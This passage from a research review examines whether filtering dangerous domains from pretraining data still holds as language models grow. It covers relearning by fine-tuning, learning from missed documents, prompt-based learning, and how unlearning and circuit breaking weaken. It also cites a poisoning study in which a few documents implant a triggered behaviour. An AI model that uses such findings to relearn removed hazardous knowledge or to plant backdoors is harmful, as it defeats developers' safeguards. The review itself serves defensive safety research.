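Loss averages over everything in a text, so studies that follow particular sentences or facts are more informative about knowledge. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, and counted the passes each model needed before its top prediction was right for 90% of the tokens. The number of passes fell steadily as models grew, and larger models still needed fewer when all sizes used the same learning rate. Nouns and numbers, which carry much of the factual content, were among the first words the models memorised.

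One exception came when Tirumala and colleagues trained models to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Smaller models reached the lower thresholds faster, and larger ones were faster only at thresholds above about 60 to 70%. This matters little for chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word. A bigger limitation is that the study's models started from random weights, whereas a model being retrained on a removed domain already knows English. Many of the tokens the study's models "memorised" would have been ordinary words that anyone fluent in English could predict, so some of the larger models' speed came from learning English faster.

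Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, avoided that problem by starting from partly trained models and adding facts that nobody could have known. They wrote passages about fictional people and events, such as a fortieth government of Mars, and inserted them into the continued pretraining of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. After each exposure, they measured the increase in the probability that the model assigned to the missing phrase in a sentence about the passage.

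Each exposure to a new fact raised its probability more in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. This held whether the model saw a passage once, ten times in the same words or ten times in different words. The gain was no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 170 billion, even with the learning rate held constant. Extra parameters therefore apparently made the models better at absorbing new facts, but extra pretraining on other subjects didn't. The experiment tested only two sizes, so it can't show how quickly the gain grows with model size. A larger increase in probability also doesn't translate directly into fewer exposures before a model can answer a question.

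Size also affects how much relearning damages a model. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that models learned about new individuals slowly during fine-tuning, while their knowledge of individuals from pretraining dropped quickly. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models forget less of what they have memorised as training continues. If this also holds for fine-tuning, larger models would lose less of their general ability when retrained.

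### Reviving a fact and learning it for the first time

A model's knowledge of most real facts is a matter of degree. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the codes that a standard catalogue assigns to 800 medical terms. For example, the code for ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251. They asked the model for each code 50 times, with some randomness in its answers. If it gave the right code at least once, they counted it as having latent knowledge of that pair, even if its usual answer was wrong.

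They then fine-tuned the model on all 800 pairs for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and recorded when it first gave each correct code. This is a time-to-event analysis, the method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. On average, the model took 2.9 epochs to learn a pair if it had latent knowledge of it and 11.4 if it had none. Averaged over the whole run, the model was about 2.6 times as likely to learn a remaining pair at any given point if it had latent knowledge of it. It learned pairs faster when its latent knowledge was stronger, and those it had got right in at least 10% of its attempts took a single epoch.

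About 30% of the pairs without latent knowledge had still not been learned after 20 epochs, so the averages understate the difference. Some of the difference may reflect how common the pairs are, but latent knowledge remained the strongest predictor after Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi allowed for how often the terms and codes appear in the medical literature.

They also fine-tuned the model on 400 terms from a second catalogue and withheld 400 others. Before fine-tuning, the model got the codes for 379 of the withheld terms wrong. Afterwards, it got only 22 of those right, and they were concentrated among the few for which it had latent knowledge. Deeb and Roger's test of unlearned models relied on the same principle.

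Model size could affect the revival of latent knowledge differently from the learning of new facts, and a test on real facts mixes the two. *The Future of Facts* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that factual recall generally improves with size, so a larger model will usually have traces of more facts. Suppose that a small model has latent knowledge of 10% of a set of facts and a large one has latent knowledge of 50%. If Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's averages applied to both models, the small one would take 10.6 epochs per fact and the large one 7.2. The large model would seem to learn faster, with about a third fewer epochs per fact, even though both models learned new facts at the same rate.

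Filtering is meant to remove those traces. If it works, that third disappears, and only a real advantage in learning something for the first time would make larger models easier to retrain. Unlearning tends to leave the traces in place, and larger models have more of them. This would help explain why RMU weakened so quickly with size in Rathi and Radford's test. It also fits Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, in which relearning biology took 6.5 times as many tokens after filtering as after RMU.

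Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested only one model, so they couldn't compare model sizes. Their catalogue codes are also arbitrary, which makes them a clean test of memory, but they are unlike most of what someone would want to learn about a subject.

A relearning test could distinguish getting used to the form of the questions from learning the facts themselves by scoring known and unknown facts separately. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) fine-tuned models on a mixture of facts they knew well and facts they didn't know. Improvement on the known facts could only come from getting used to the form of the questions, while improvement on the unknown facts measured new learning. The medical tests did not include this control.

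### New facts at several model sizes

Studies that teach new facts to models of different sizes are the closest match to a filtered domain, and their results are mixed. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found no advantage for larger models. They took obscure facts from a biomedical database, such as which proteins interact, and dropped any that a model could already recall. They then fine-tuned each model on a few facts at a time and counted the epochs until it could recall them all. They tested both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the weights.

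| Models | LoRA, epochs | Full fine-tuning, epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 3B | 10.9 and 10.9 | 2.1 and 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | 9.8 and 10.4 | 2.6 and 2.4 |

The range of sizes is narrow, and every model used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. Even so, if the transfer law applied to repetitions of a fact, tripling the parameters would have cut the number of epochs about tenfold, and no reduction close to that occurred. Before training, the models answered between 3.8% and 6.0% of the questions correctly, and larger models did not tend to do better, so they probably had few extra traces of the facts to revive.

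In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues taught 1,000 facts at once to models with up to 8 billion parameters. All the models could recall nearly all the facts, but they did badly on questions that required combining two facts. For the biomedical facts, accuracy on those questions rose with model size, from 10% for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 18% for the one with 8 billion. For a set of facts about academic papers, it stayed between 5% and 8%, with no consistent trend. Someone retraining a model on a dangerous subject would need it to combine facts, so a test of simple recall could make the model look more helpful than it is.

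The wording of the training data can matter more than doubling the model's size. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught new facts to Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters by repeating the same statements. At both sizes, scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking, which accepted roughly correct answers, than under strict marking. Training on varied examples of each fact, including questions and implications, reduced the difference to 3 or 4 points.

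Larger models recalled more after fine-tuning in the unlearning study *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, which first trained Qwen2.5 models on biographies of invented people. Scores for reproducing answers to the original questions rose with model size to the power 0.269, but the exponent was only 0.111 when the questions were paraphrased. A tenfold larger model would therefore score 1.9 times as high on exact reproduction but only 1.3 times as high on paraphrased recall, which is the better guide to usable knowledge.

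These exponents don't apply directly to the erosion argument. They describe how much a model recalls after a given amount of training, whereas the argument depends on how much training a model needs to relearn knowledge to a given level of recall. Exact reproduction was also close to its maximum at 7 billion parameters, so its trend can't continue much further.

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) tested the widest range of model sizes, from 500 million to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 75 pieces of hypothetical news, including new mathematical operations and changes to software, and five questions about the consequences of each. Models with 3 billion parameters or more answered well when the news was in the prompt, but fine-tuning on the news itself worked poorly, even for the largest model.

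Results improved greatly when each model wrote questions and answers about the news and then trained on them, and larger models now did better than smaller ones. Larger models also write better material, so Park and colleagues trained every model on every other model's material to test whether this explained the advantage. Better material explained only part of the advantage, because success also required a sufficiently capable model.

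On the mathematical news, there were early signs that models above 3 billion parameters reached similar accuracy for the same fine-tuning compute. A model ten times larger would therefore need about a tenth of the training tokens. This gain in sample efficiency is well short of the 129-fold gain in the transfer law. Models of every size wrote their own training tokens, starting from the same short news item.

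### Distinct text and repetition

The number of examples needed for relearning depends on how much distinct information the fine-tuning text contains and how often the model has to see it, and model size may affect the two differently. In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's test of catalogue codes, each epoch presented every condition and its code in five different wordings, so the model saw a pair it had no trace of about 57 times, on average, before learning it. A much better learner might need to see each pair only once, but it would still need the whole list, because no model, however large, could work out the code for ataxia from the codes for other conditions.

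Someone with the list can repeat it in training using only more compute, and can use a model to reword it. For facts that nobody could guess, greater sample efficiency therefore saves compute but barely changes how much source material is needed. If a person's main difficulty is finding reliable text, the safety margin for such facts should stay mostly intact as models grow.

Python is different because programs follow rules. A model that has learned some of the rules can infer others, and a larger model can presumably infer more of them from the same programs. The saving described by the transfer law is in distinct text. A dangerous subject will contain some material of each kind, and the data needed to relearn it would fall with model size mainly for the parts that follow from general principles or from subjects the developer kept. A capable model might also reconstruct those parts without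 any fine-tuning.

Even for learnable skills, the advantage of size may level off. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. Larger models improved more from the same number of problems. The measure of learning efficiency was the slope k in a plot of log error against log data, and it followed

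k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

where N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half the maximum efficiency, K_max. Most of the gains came below 32 billion parameters. The same formula fitted Llama models with up to 70 billion.

These models could already do mathematics before the training, and the training did little to improve their programming or science. The experiment is therefore closer to strengthening an existing skill than to learning a removed subject. Repetition again did little harm up to a point. Using each problem up to 25 times worked about as well as using the same total number of different problems, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting.

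Predictions for the largest models depend heavily on whether the data needed follows a power law or levels off. Extending the transfer law from 1 billion to 3 trillion parameters, roughly the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, would cut the fine-tuning text needed by a factor of about 20 million, to practically none. If relearning levels off as it did in Tan and colleagues' experiments, most of the reduction would come before models reach 100 billion parameters, and a relearning test on a 32-billion-parameter model would be a much better guide to Kimi than one on a 1-billion-parameter model.

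## Learning from the few documents a filter misses

Filters miss some relevant text, so a filtered model may have learned a little about the removed domain before anyone retrains it. This leakage reduces the fine-tuning needed to reach a fixed target because the model starts closer to it. If larger models learn more from the same missed text, they could need less fine-tuning than smaller models even if fine-tuning worked no better on them.

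Some leakage follows from how developers design filters. The stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* deleted any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, so a document that discussed the subject in ordinary words could get through. In the last stage of pretraining, the weaker filter sent flagged documents to a classifier for a second check, which kept more harmless documents but also more documents about the subject.

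A model may need very little text to learn what a filter was meant to remove. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI trained on English documents. A few of those documents contained stray French phrases, and the model picked up some basic French.

### Sample efficiency in pretraining

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) provides the classic evidence that larger models learn from less text. In its experiments on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the larger ones reached any given loss with fewer steps and fewer examples. A very large model needed almost 100 times fewer examples than the smallest model that could reach the same loss.

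They summarised the joint effect of model size N and dataset size D in one formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size and the second is the loss due to limited data. With their constants (α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.095, N_c = 8.8 × 10¹³ and D_c = 5.4 × 10¹³), solving for D gives the amount of text needed to reach a fixed loss:

| Target loss | 100 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
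|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 1.1 billion tokens | 0.56 billion tokens |
| 2.85 | 12 billion tokens | 1.0 billion tokens |
| 2.80 | out of reach | 1.3 billion tokens |

The larger model's advantage therefore depends on the target loss. It needs half as much text as the smaller model to reach an easy target and a twelfth as much to reach a harder one. The smaller model can't get below a loss of about 2.83 with any amount of text.

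The formula describes average loss on a whole collection of web text, but leakage involves a small amount of unusual text within a very large collection. Kaplan and colleagues also reported that their formula fitted the smallest datasets poorly. Predicting how much a model learns from a few missed documents also requires knowing how learning from them competes with everything else the model is learning.

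### How common text overwrites rare text

*Why Larger Models Learn More* explains this competition with a simple network that learns many tasks at once. Each task has several features, which are patterns in the input that help to predict the answer. The usefulness of a feature is

utility = π × λ

where π is the share of training examples that come from the task and λ is the feature's strength, or how much it reduces the error on that task. A network of width N has room for N features. The paper proves that the lowest total loss comes from keeping the N features with the highest utility. A narrow network can therefore fail to learn a rare task however long it trains, even if it could easily learn that task alone.

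The network learns something from each rare example, but common examples then overwrite it. Suppose a network has room for only one feature but must learn two unrelated tasks, one rare and one common. Each rare example turns the feature slightly towards the rare task, and each common example turns it part of the way back. After G common examples, the fraction of the rare update that remains is about e^(−2ηG), where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, about 14% remains after 100 common examples and almost nothing after 1,000.

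A wider network can learn the common tasks well and still have room to spare. Common examples then produce little error, so their updates are weak and what the network learned from the last rare example survives until the next. The network can keep a rare feature once it reaches a critical width:

N_crit = the smallest N for which μ_N ≤ π_r λ_r

Here μ_N is the utility of the Nth most useful common feature, and π_r and λ_r are the frequency and strength of the rare feature.

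To see what a filter does to this width, suppose that 1% of the training text concerns a removed domain with a single feature of strength 1. The other 99% has features with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. (All these numbers are invented.) The rare feature has a utility of 0.01. The ninth common feature is slightly more useful, at 0.012, and the tenth slightly less, at 0.0099, so the critical width is 10. Filtering makes the rare feature rarer:

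| Share of the domain's text that the filter misses | Utility of the rare feature | Critical width |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 0.01 | 10 |
| 10% | about 0.001 | 32 |
| 1% | about 0.0001 | 100 |

A filter that catches 99% of the text completely prevents a network with a width between 10 and 100 from learning the feature, but at a width of 100 the network learns it despite the filter. In a language model of fixed depth, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so a model ten times as wide has about 100 times as many parameters. If the strengths of the common features fell more slowly (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on), the same filter would raise the critical width 100-fold.

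### Testing the explanation in language models

To test this in realistic conditions, the researchers pretrained OLMo models, an open family of language models, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They mixed into the training data examples of an invented task in which 100 random words had a secret order. Each example gave two of the words, followed by a third word that indicated whether the first two were in order. The researchers held back half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing, so a model had to work out the order to do well on them.

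The task's frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per training batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the task at much lower frequencies than smaller ones, and they also did well on the held-back pairs.

The spacing of examples also mattered. The models learned the task less well when the researchers supplied 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in each batch, keeping the total the same. This is consistent with models forgetting between exposures, and the larger models retained more from one set of examples to the next.

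They also measured whether ordinary text disturbed the neurons involved in the task by comparing the update from ordinary text with the update that would most improve the task. They used a similarity score on which zero means the two updates are unrelated. In the model with 20 million parameters, the score averaged 0.10 and varied widely between batches. In the model with 1 billion, it averaged less than 0.0001 and varied much less.

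Even the rarest version of the task would have appeared about 5,000 times in a full run of 50,000 batches. A good filter might leave far fewer documents on a dangerous subject, and the researchers caution that models could behave differently at more extreme frequencies.

This explanation applies better to leakage than to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model only on the removed domain eliminates the competition from common text, so a small model can then learn material that it kept losing during pretraining. Small and large models could therefore differ more in what they learn from missed documents than in how fast they learn during fine-tuning.

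### Rare facts and thresholds

Larger models also learn more rare facts from ordinary text. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained four types of model on the same Wikipedia text, each at roughly 200 million and 400 million parameters. They estimated how often each fact appeared by counting the sentences that named both parts of it, such as a country and its capital, and then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. The table shows the change in accuracy from the smaller model to the larger:

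| Model type | Facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions | Facts with 1,024 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.2% to 28.6% | 83.4% to 87.5% |
| Llama | 29.1% to 32.7% | 88.7% to 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 26.4% to 29.0% | 79.4% to 82.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 26.8% to 30.5% | 82.2% to 81.4% |

All four larger models did better on the rarer facts, but only two did better on the common ones. The gains were small. The smaller Llama model scored slightly higher on rare facts than the larger GPT-2 model, so the type of model mattered about as much as its size. Christoph and colleagues left open whether the trend continues above 1 billion parameters.

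The improvement can also be sudden. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models of several sizes on the mixture. Small models learned almost none of the biographies, but above a certain size, accuracy jumped to more than 60%. Longer training barely helped models below that size. One with 70 million parameters had still learned almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

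They found that a model learned a fact only if it appeared above a minimum frequency, and that this frequency fell with model size M roughly as M^(−1.152). By that formula, a model has to be about 54 times larger to learn a fact that is 100 times rarer, compared with about 100 times larger for the simple network above. A filter that removed 99% of the mentions of a fact would therefore stop models from learning it only up to about 54 times the size of the smallest model that could learn it without the filter. The minimum frequency also appeared to fall with size for real facts from Wikipedia, although the rate differed between the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families.

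This is a problem for anyone testing a filter on small models. A model just below the threshold seems to have learned nothing from the missed text, so testing it doesn't show that a somewhat larger model would learn most of it. Gu and colleagues make the same point about choosing training data, where results from small models may be of little or no use in predicting what larger ones will learn from a rare subject.

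How much a model learns also depends on which documents the filter misses. When Gu and colleagues threw out half of their 1.28 million biographies and repeated the rest twice as often, the share of the original set that a 410-million-parameter model learned rose from almost none to 37%. So a model could learn more from a few missed documents with copies all over the web than from the same amount of text spread thinly across the subject. A filter's average error rate doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

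### How classifier errors weaken filtering

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of classifier errors by adding more of them. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They randomly switched a proportion r of its labels between "medical" and "not medical", and then trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. If a is the classifier's original accuracy, 0.89, the new error rate is

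error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

Switching 10% of the labels, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%.

As labeling errors increased, the compute gap between filtered and unfiltered models on medical text shrank as a power law. The first few extra errors weakened the filter most, and further errors made little difference once the labels were already poor. Improving an already good classifier could therefore make the filter much more effective.

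However, random errors let through a little of every kind of text, while a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds repeatedly. If Gu and colleagues' results carry over to filtering, a model could learn more from those repeated misses than the experiment suggests.

A developer can compensate by setting the classifier to delete anything even slightly suspicious. Rathi and Radford found that this worked better for larger models, because they could still learn the permitted subjects from what remained, although heavier filtering always reduced general performance somewhat. But this relies on larger models learning well from less text, and the same ability would help them learn the removed domain from whatever the filter still missed.

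There is little evidence on whether other defences withstand leakage. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the quality of their classifier, so the increase in relearning difficulty they found for suppression may depend on how much medical text the classifier missed. Gradient masking confines what a model learns about a subject to weights that the developer can delete, and it is meant to work even when some text is missed.

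### Leaving in a known fraction

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) controlled the amount of leakage directly. They trained models with 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters on chess games but kept only a chosen fraction of the training signal for one skill, getting the king out of check. The remaining replies to check stayed in the input, but the models were not trained to predict them.

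They compared models at equal background loss, meaning loss on everything except the chosen skill, to separate the effect of the missing signal from general progress. Models trained with 10% of the signal learned the skill at a background loss 0.29 to 0.49 lower than models trained with all of it. This gap changed by at most 0.03 for each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models still learned the skill earlier in training because their background loss fell faster.

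A simple formula predicted the results. If f is the fraction of the signal that remains, then

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

where the odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. Odds(1) are those of a model with the full signal, and odds(0) those of a model with none. The formula worked without any adjustment for chess and for the capitals of countries in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on web text. For several other skills, it worked only after Marosi and Antal fitted extra parameters.

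Suppose that 3% of the signal leaks through, and that a model with none of it would almost never answer correctly. The formula then gives:

| Unfiltered model's chance of a correct answer | Unfiltered model's odds | Filtered model's odds | Filtered model's chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 99% | 99 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 30 | 97% |

The filtered model's odds are 3% of the unfiltered model's in every row, so the filter is equally strong throughout by that measure. But the weakest filtered model would get most of the questions wrong, while the strongest would get almost all of them right.

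In the chess models, the gap in log odds widened as background loss fell. Over the same range of background loss, it grew by 1.39 for models with none of the signal but only 0.22 for models with 30% of it. Leakage seems to limit how far a filtered model can fall behind.

Even with a perfect filter, a model could still learn some of the removed knowledge from the remaining data. In chess positions where the king was in check and several replies were legal, a 64-million-parameter model that had received no training signal for those positions ranked the move actually played first among the legal replies 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance. The model without that signal had learned what makes a good move from the rest of the games, although it still gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check.

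Marosi and Antal also restored the missing signal and measured how quickly models learned the skill. The most advanced chess models needed less than 1% as many tokens as a new model of the same size, or up to 7.5% when counting the steps needed to restart the optimizer. As a control, they taught the same models an equally difficult rule with scrambled moves, which took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the real rule. The saving therefore came more from the models having already partly learned this skill than from their being faster learners in general.

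Models also needed less data to relearn the skill as they improved at everything else. Once a model was good enough overall that one trained on all the data would have had the skill at the same stage, each further unit of log odds cut the data needed about tenfold in chess and on web text. A 7-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern with the programming language Rust, after a filter removed 97% of the Rust text. All these amounts are relative to the data needed to train a new model of the same size, so they don't show how the absolute number of tokens changes with size.

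### The U-shaped scaling conjecture

If scaling is U-shaped, filtered models will fall further behind unfiltered ones as they grow, up to some size, and then catch up by learning from the few samples the filter misses. Rathi and Radford mention grokking, in which a model that has memorised examples later learns the rule behind them, as a possible mechanism.

For facts that nobody could guess, a plateau seems more likely than a reversal. If a filter misses 1% of the mentions of every fact, then by Gu and colleagues' formula, a filtered model of any size would know about as much as an unfiltered model 54 times smaller. At 20 tokens per parameter, the filtered model would take about 3,000 times as much compute to train, and this ratio would be the same at every size. Larger filtered models would know more than smaller ones, but so would the unfiltered models they are compared with. Marosi and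 Antal's formula also gives a constant ratio of odds once leakage accounts for most of what the filtered model knows.

A reversal is more plausible for material that follows rules, because a model that worked out a rule from a few missed examples would have little left to gain from the text the filter removed. In the OLMo experiments, a second invented task used a form of addition. Only larger models that saw the task relatively often went from memorising the examples to applying the rule, so even they needed many examples.

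Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about the same small number of documents could teach models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters a simple behaviour that a trigger sets off. However, such a behaviour is far simpler than a body of knowledge.

To confirm the conjecture, researchers would need to train pairs of filtered and unfiltered models at many sizes, leaving a known share of the removed domain in the filtered models' training text. The filtered models' compute disadvantage would have to rise with size and then fall. A third set of models, trained on no text from that domain, would show whether the larger filtered models had learned the subject from the leaked documents or inferred it from related material.

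The choice of test also matters. In the table based on Marosi and Antal's formula, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrinks from 69 percentage points to 24 and then 3, although the ratio of their odds never changes. On an ordinary exam, this could look like U-shaped scaling even if the gap shrank only because the unfiltered model was nearing the maximum score. But for someone seeking dangerous knowledge, the filtered model's rising score would matter more than why the gap shrank.

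Nobody has yet found the model size at which the benefit of filtering starts to shrink. The benefit was still growing at 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size Rathi and Radford tested, and they called for tests above 7 billion. Their label-noise experiment stopped at 521 million. Marosi and Antal reached 7 billion, but only for a few narrow subjects. Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3.1 Pro lost less than ten percentage points on the company's hacking test after filtering. A shrinking benefit could explain that small loss, but a filter that missed relevant documents or the overlap between hacking and ordinary programming could explain it equally well.

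Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still help after a reversal, because a model would have to reason at length about the removed domain, which would give monitoring systems more chances to detect it. This works when the developer runs the model on its own servers. It doesn't help with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without monitoring.

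## Learning a removed domain from the prompt

Someone who has documents on a removed domain can paste them into the prompt, or have a search tool add them, instead of training the model on them. This is called in-context learning. The model uses the documents while it answers, but its weights don't change. Filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters can already answer questions this way about facts they never learned. There is much less evidence that a model can learn a whole missing field from its prompt, although larger models tend to make better use of unfamiliar material.

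### A cost that fine-tuning tests don't count

Relearning tests count the training steps or tokens a model needs to reach a target level of performance. In-context learning takes no training steps, so a model could fail to relearn a removed domain after hundreds of millions of tokens of fine-tuning and still answer correctly when given the relevant page in its prompt.

Reading does cost something. A model with N parameters uses roughly 2N operations to read a token, about a third of what it takes to train on one. If D is the number of fine-tuning tokens and T is the amount of text supplied with each question, then:

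- fine-tuning once = 6ND
- answering q questions from the prompt = 2NTq

The prompt is cheaper until q reaches 3D/T. An abstract of a scientific paper is around 300 tokens. Compared with the 305 million tokens of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*, supplying one abstract per question would stay cheaper for about 3 million questions. But if every question needed the whole collection of documents in the prompt, T would equal D, and a single training pass would cost less after three questions. (This ignores the savings from storing and reusing the model's work on a repeated prompt.)

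N cancels out of the comparison, so using a larger model doesn't reduce the compute needed for prompting relative to fine-tuning. Size matters because it affects how much a model can do with a given page. Prompting works best when the person knows which page to supply.

### The open-book test

*Deep Ignorance* contains the most direct test of a filtered model. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the removed domain and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Each question had to be answerable by an expert without the abstract, and hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The researchers then tested each model twice, first with only the questions (closed-book) and then with the relevant abstract in the prompt (open-book).

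The filtered model scored close to chance in the closed-book test but nearly as well as the unfiltered model in the open-book test. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the small remaining gap may be due to the unfiltered model combining the abstract with knowledge from its training.

This was an easy version of the task because the prompt always contained the right abstract, with nothing irrelevant or misleading beside it, and the questions were designed to be trivial for anyone who had read it. The result shows that filtering doesn't stop a model from reading about the removed domain and answering simple questions about it. It doesn't show whether the model could do anything harder with the material.

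The researchers also tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of the removed domain. Models treated this way did badly even when the answer was in the prompt, so circuit breaking makes up for a weakness of filtering. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

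The result might not hold for every kind of filtering. The *Deep Ignorance* filter deleted whole documents and let some relevant ones through, so the model still saw some of the subject's vocabulary. Token filtering hides the words themselves. Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models would repeat medical terms from a question but almost always misused them. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Such a model might struggle to understand a medical paper in its prompt.

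Loss masking could have the opposite effect. It leaves the medical words in the text, so the model is trained with them as context and would presumably do well on an open-book test. Rathi and Radford didn't run one on any of their models.

### Few-shot learning and model size

The idea that larger models learn better from their prompts goes back to OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They tested each model with no examples in the prompt, one example, and as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, scores rose faster with model size when the prompt contained examples.

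In one of the clearest cases, models had to predict the last word of a passage. Adding examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points and raised the largest model's from 76% to 86%. The examples showed the models that the answer should be exactly one word, but contained no information about the new passages. Only the larger models made good use of the one-word format.

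Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from its prompt or recognising tasks from its training. The difference hardly matters for ordinary uses, but it matters a great deal for a removed domain because successful filtering leaves nothing to recognise. The GPT-3 curves are therefore weak evidence that larger models can learn a missing subject from a few examples.

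A better test needs a model whose training data could hardly have covered the subject. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe language models trained only on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They gave these models a few randomly chosen Python functions and asked them to write new ones, using a standard set of programming problems. For comparison, they also trained models with the same designs on modern web text, which includes code.

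The models trained on old text solved more problems as training compute grew, but they improved slowly and remained far behind the modern models. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

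The scoring was also generous, because a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

A model that gets a problem right only 1% of the time would therefore have a 63% chance of solving it. Someone using the model on a subject where they can't check the answers would have a much lower chance of getting a correct one, closer to 1%.

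Some of the weakness of these models may come from scanning errors in the old books they were trained on, rather than from missing knowledge. In a controlled comparison, models trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues also found that their date filter had let some later text through. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, knew some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. If any text on programming also got through, the results would overstate what the models learned from their prompts.

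In Park and colleagues' experiments with hypothetical news, models with as few as 3 billion parameters did better with an item in the prompt than after fine-tuning on it. Prompting may therefore work better than fine-tuning for short, self-contained material, and it may not require an especially large model.

### Learning a language from one book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, is almost absent from the web, so it is a natural example of a subject missing from training. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave language models material from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, along with a word list and some translated sentences. For comparison, one of the researchers, who didn't know the language, learned it from the same materials.

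Each translation's score measures how many short runs of characters it shares with a reference translation. The best model, Claude 2, scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. The human learner scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take the whole book in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the book's grammar explanations separately from its translated example sentences in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* Nearly all of the improvement in translation came from the examples, and a small conventional translation model did about as well after fine-tuning on the same sentences. These results suggest that the model learned to translate mainly from the examples, rather than acquiring a new field from a textbook.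 Grammatical information did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was well formed.

The models did learn to translate a language they had barely encountered, so this still counts as learning from the prompt. But they seem to have matched new sentences to similar ones and made little use of the theory. If this holds for other subjects, worked examples would help a filtered model more than a textbook's explanations, and the model would do worst on problems unlike any of the examples.

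Translating Kalamang also relies heavily on the model's earlier training, which covered English, dozens of other languages, and most of the things people talk about in Kalamang. A filtered model may have less to build on in a scientific field if the filter also removed much of the related material.

### Unfamiliar rules and subjects

Newer benchmarks cover a much wider range of material. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 500 sets of documents, written by experts, containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have seen. Some experts invented this knowledge, for example by writing the laws and court cases of a fictional country. Others altered real material or used very obscure or recent sources. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the 1,899 tasks based on them.

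With the documents, the ten models solved 17.2% on average. GPT-5.1 did best, at 23.7%. Results varied with what the documents supplied:

| Material in the prompt | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | 25% | 18% |
| A system of rules | 24% | 17% |
| A procedure to carry out | 24% | 19% |
| Data or a simulation to work out | 18% | 12% |

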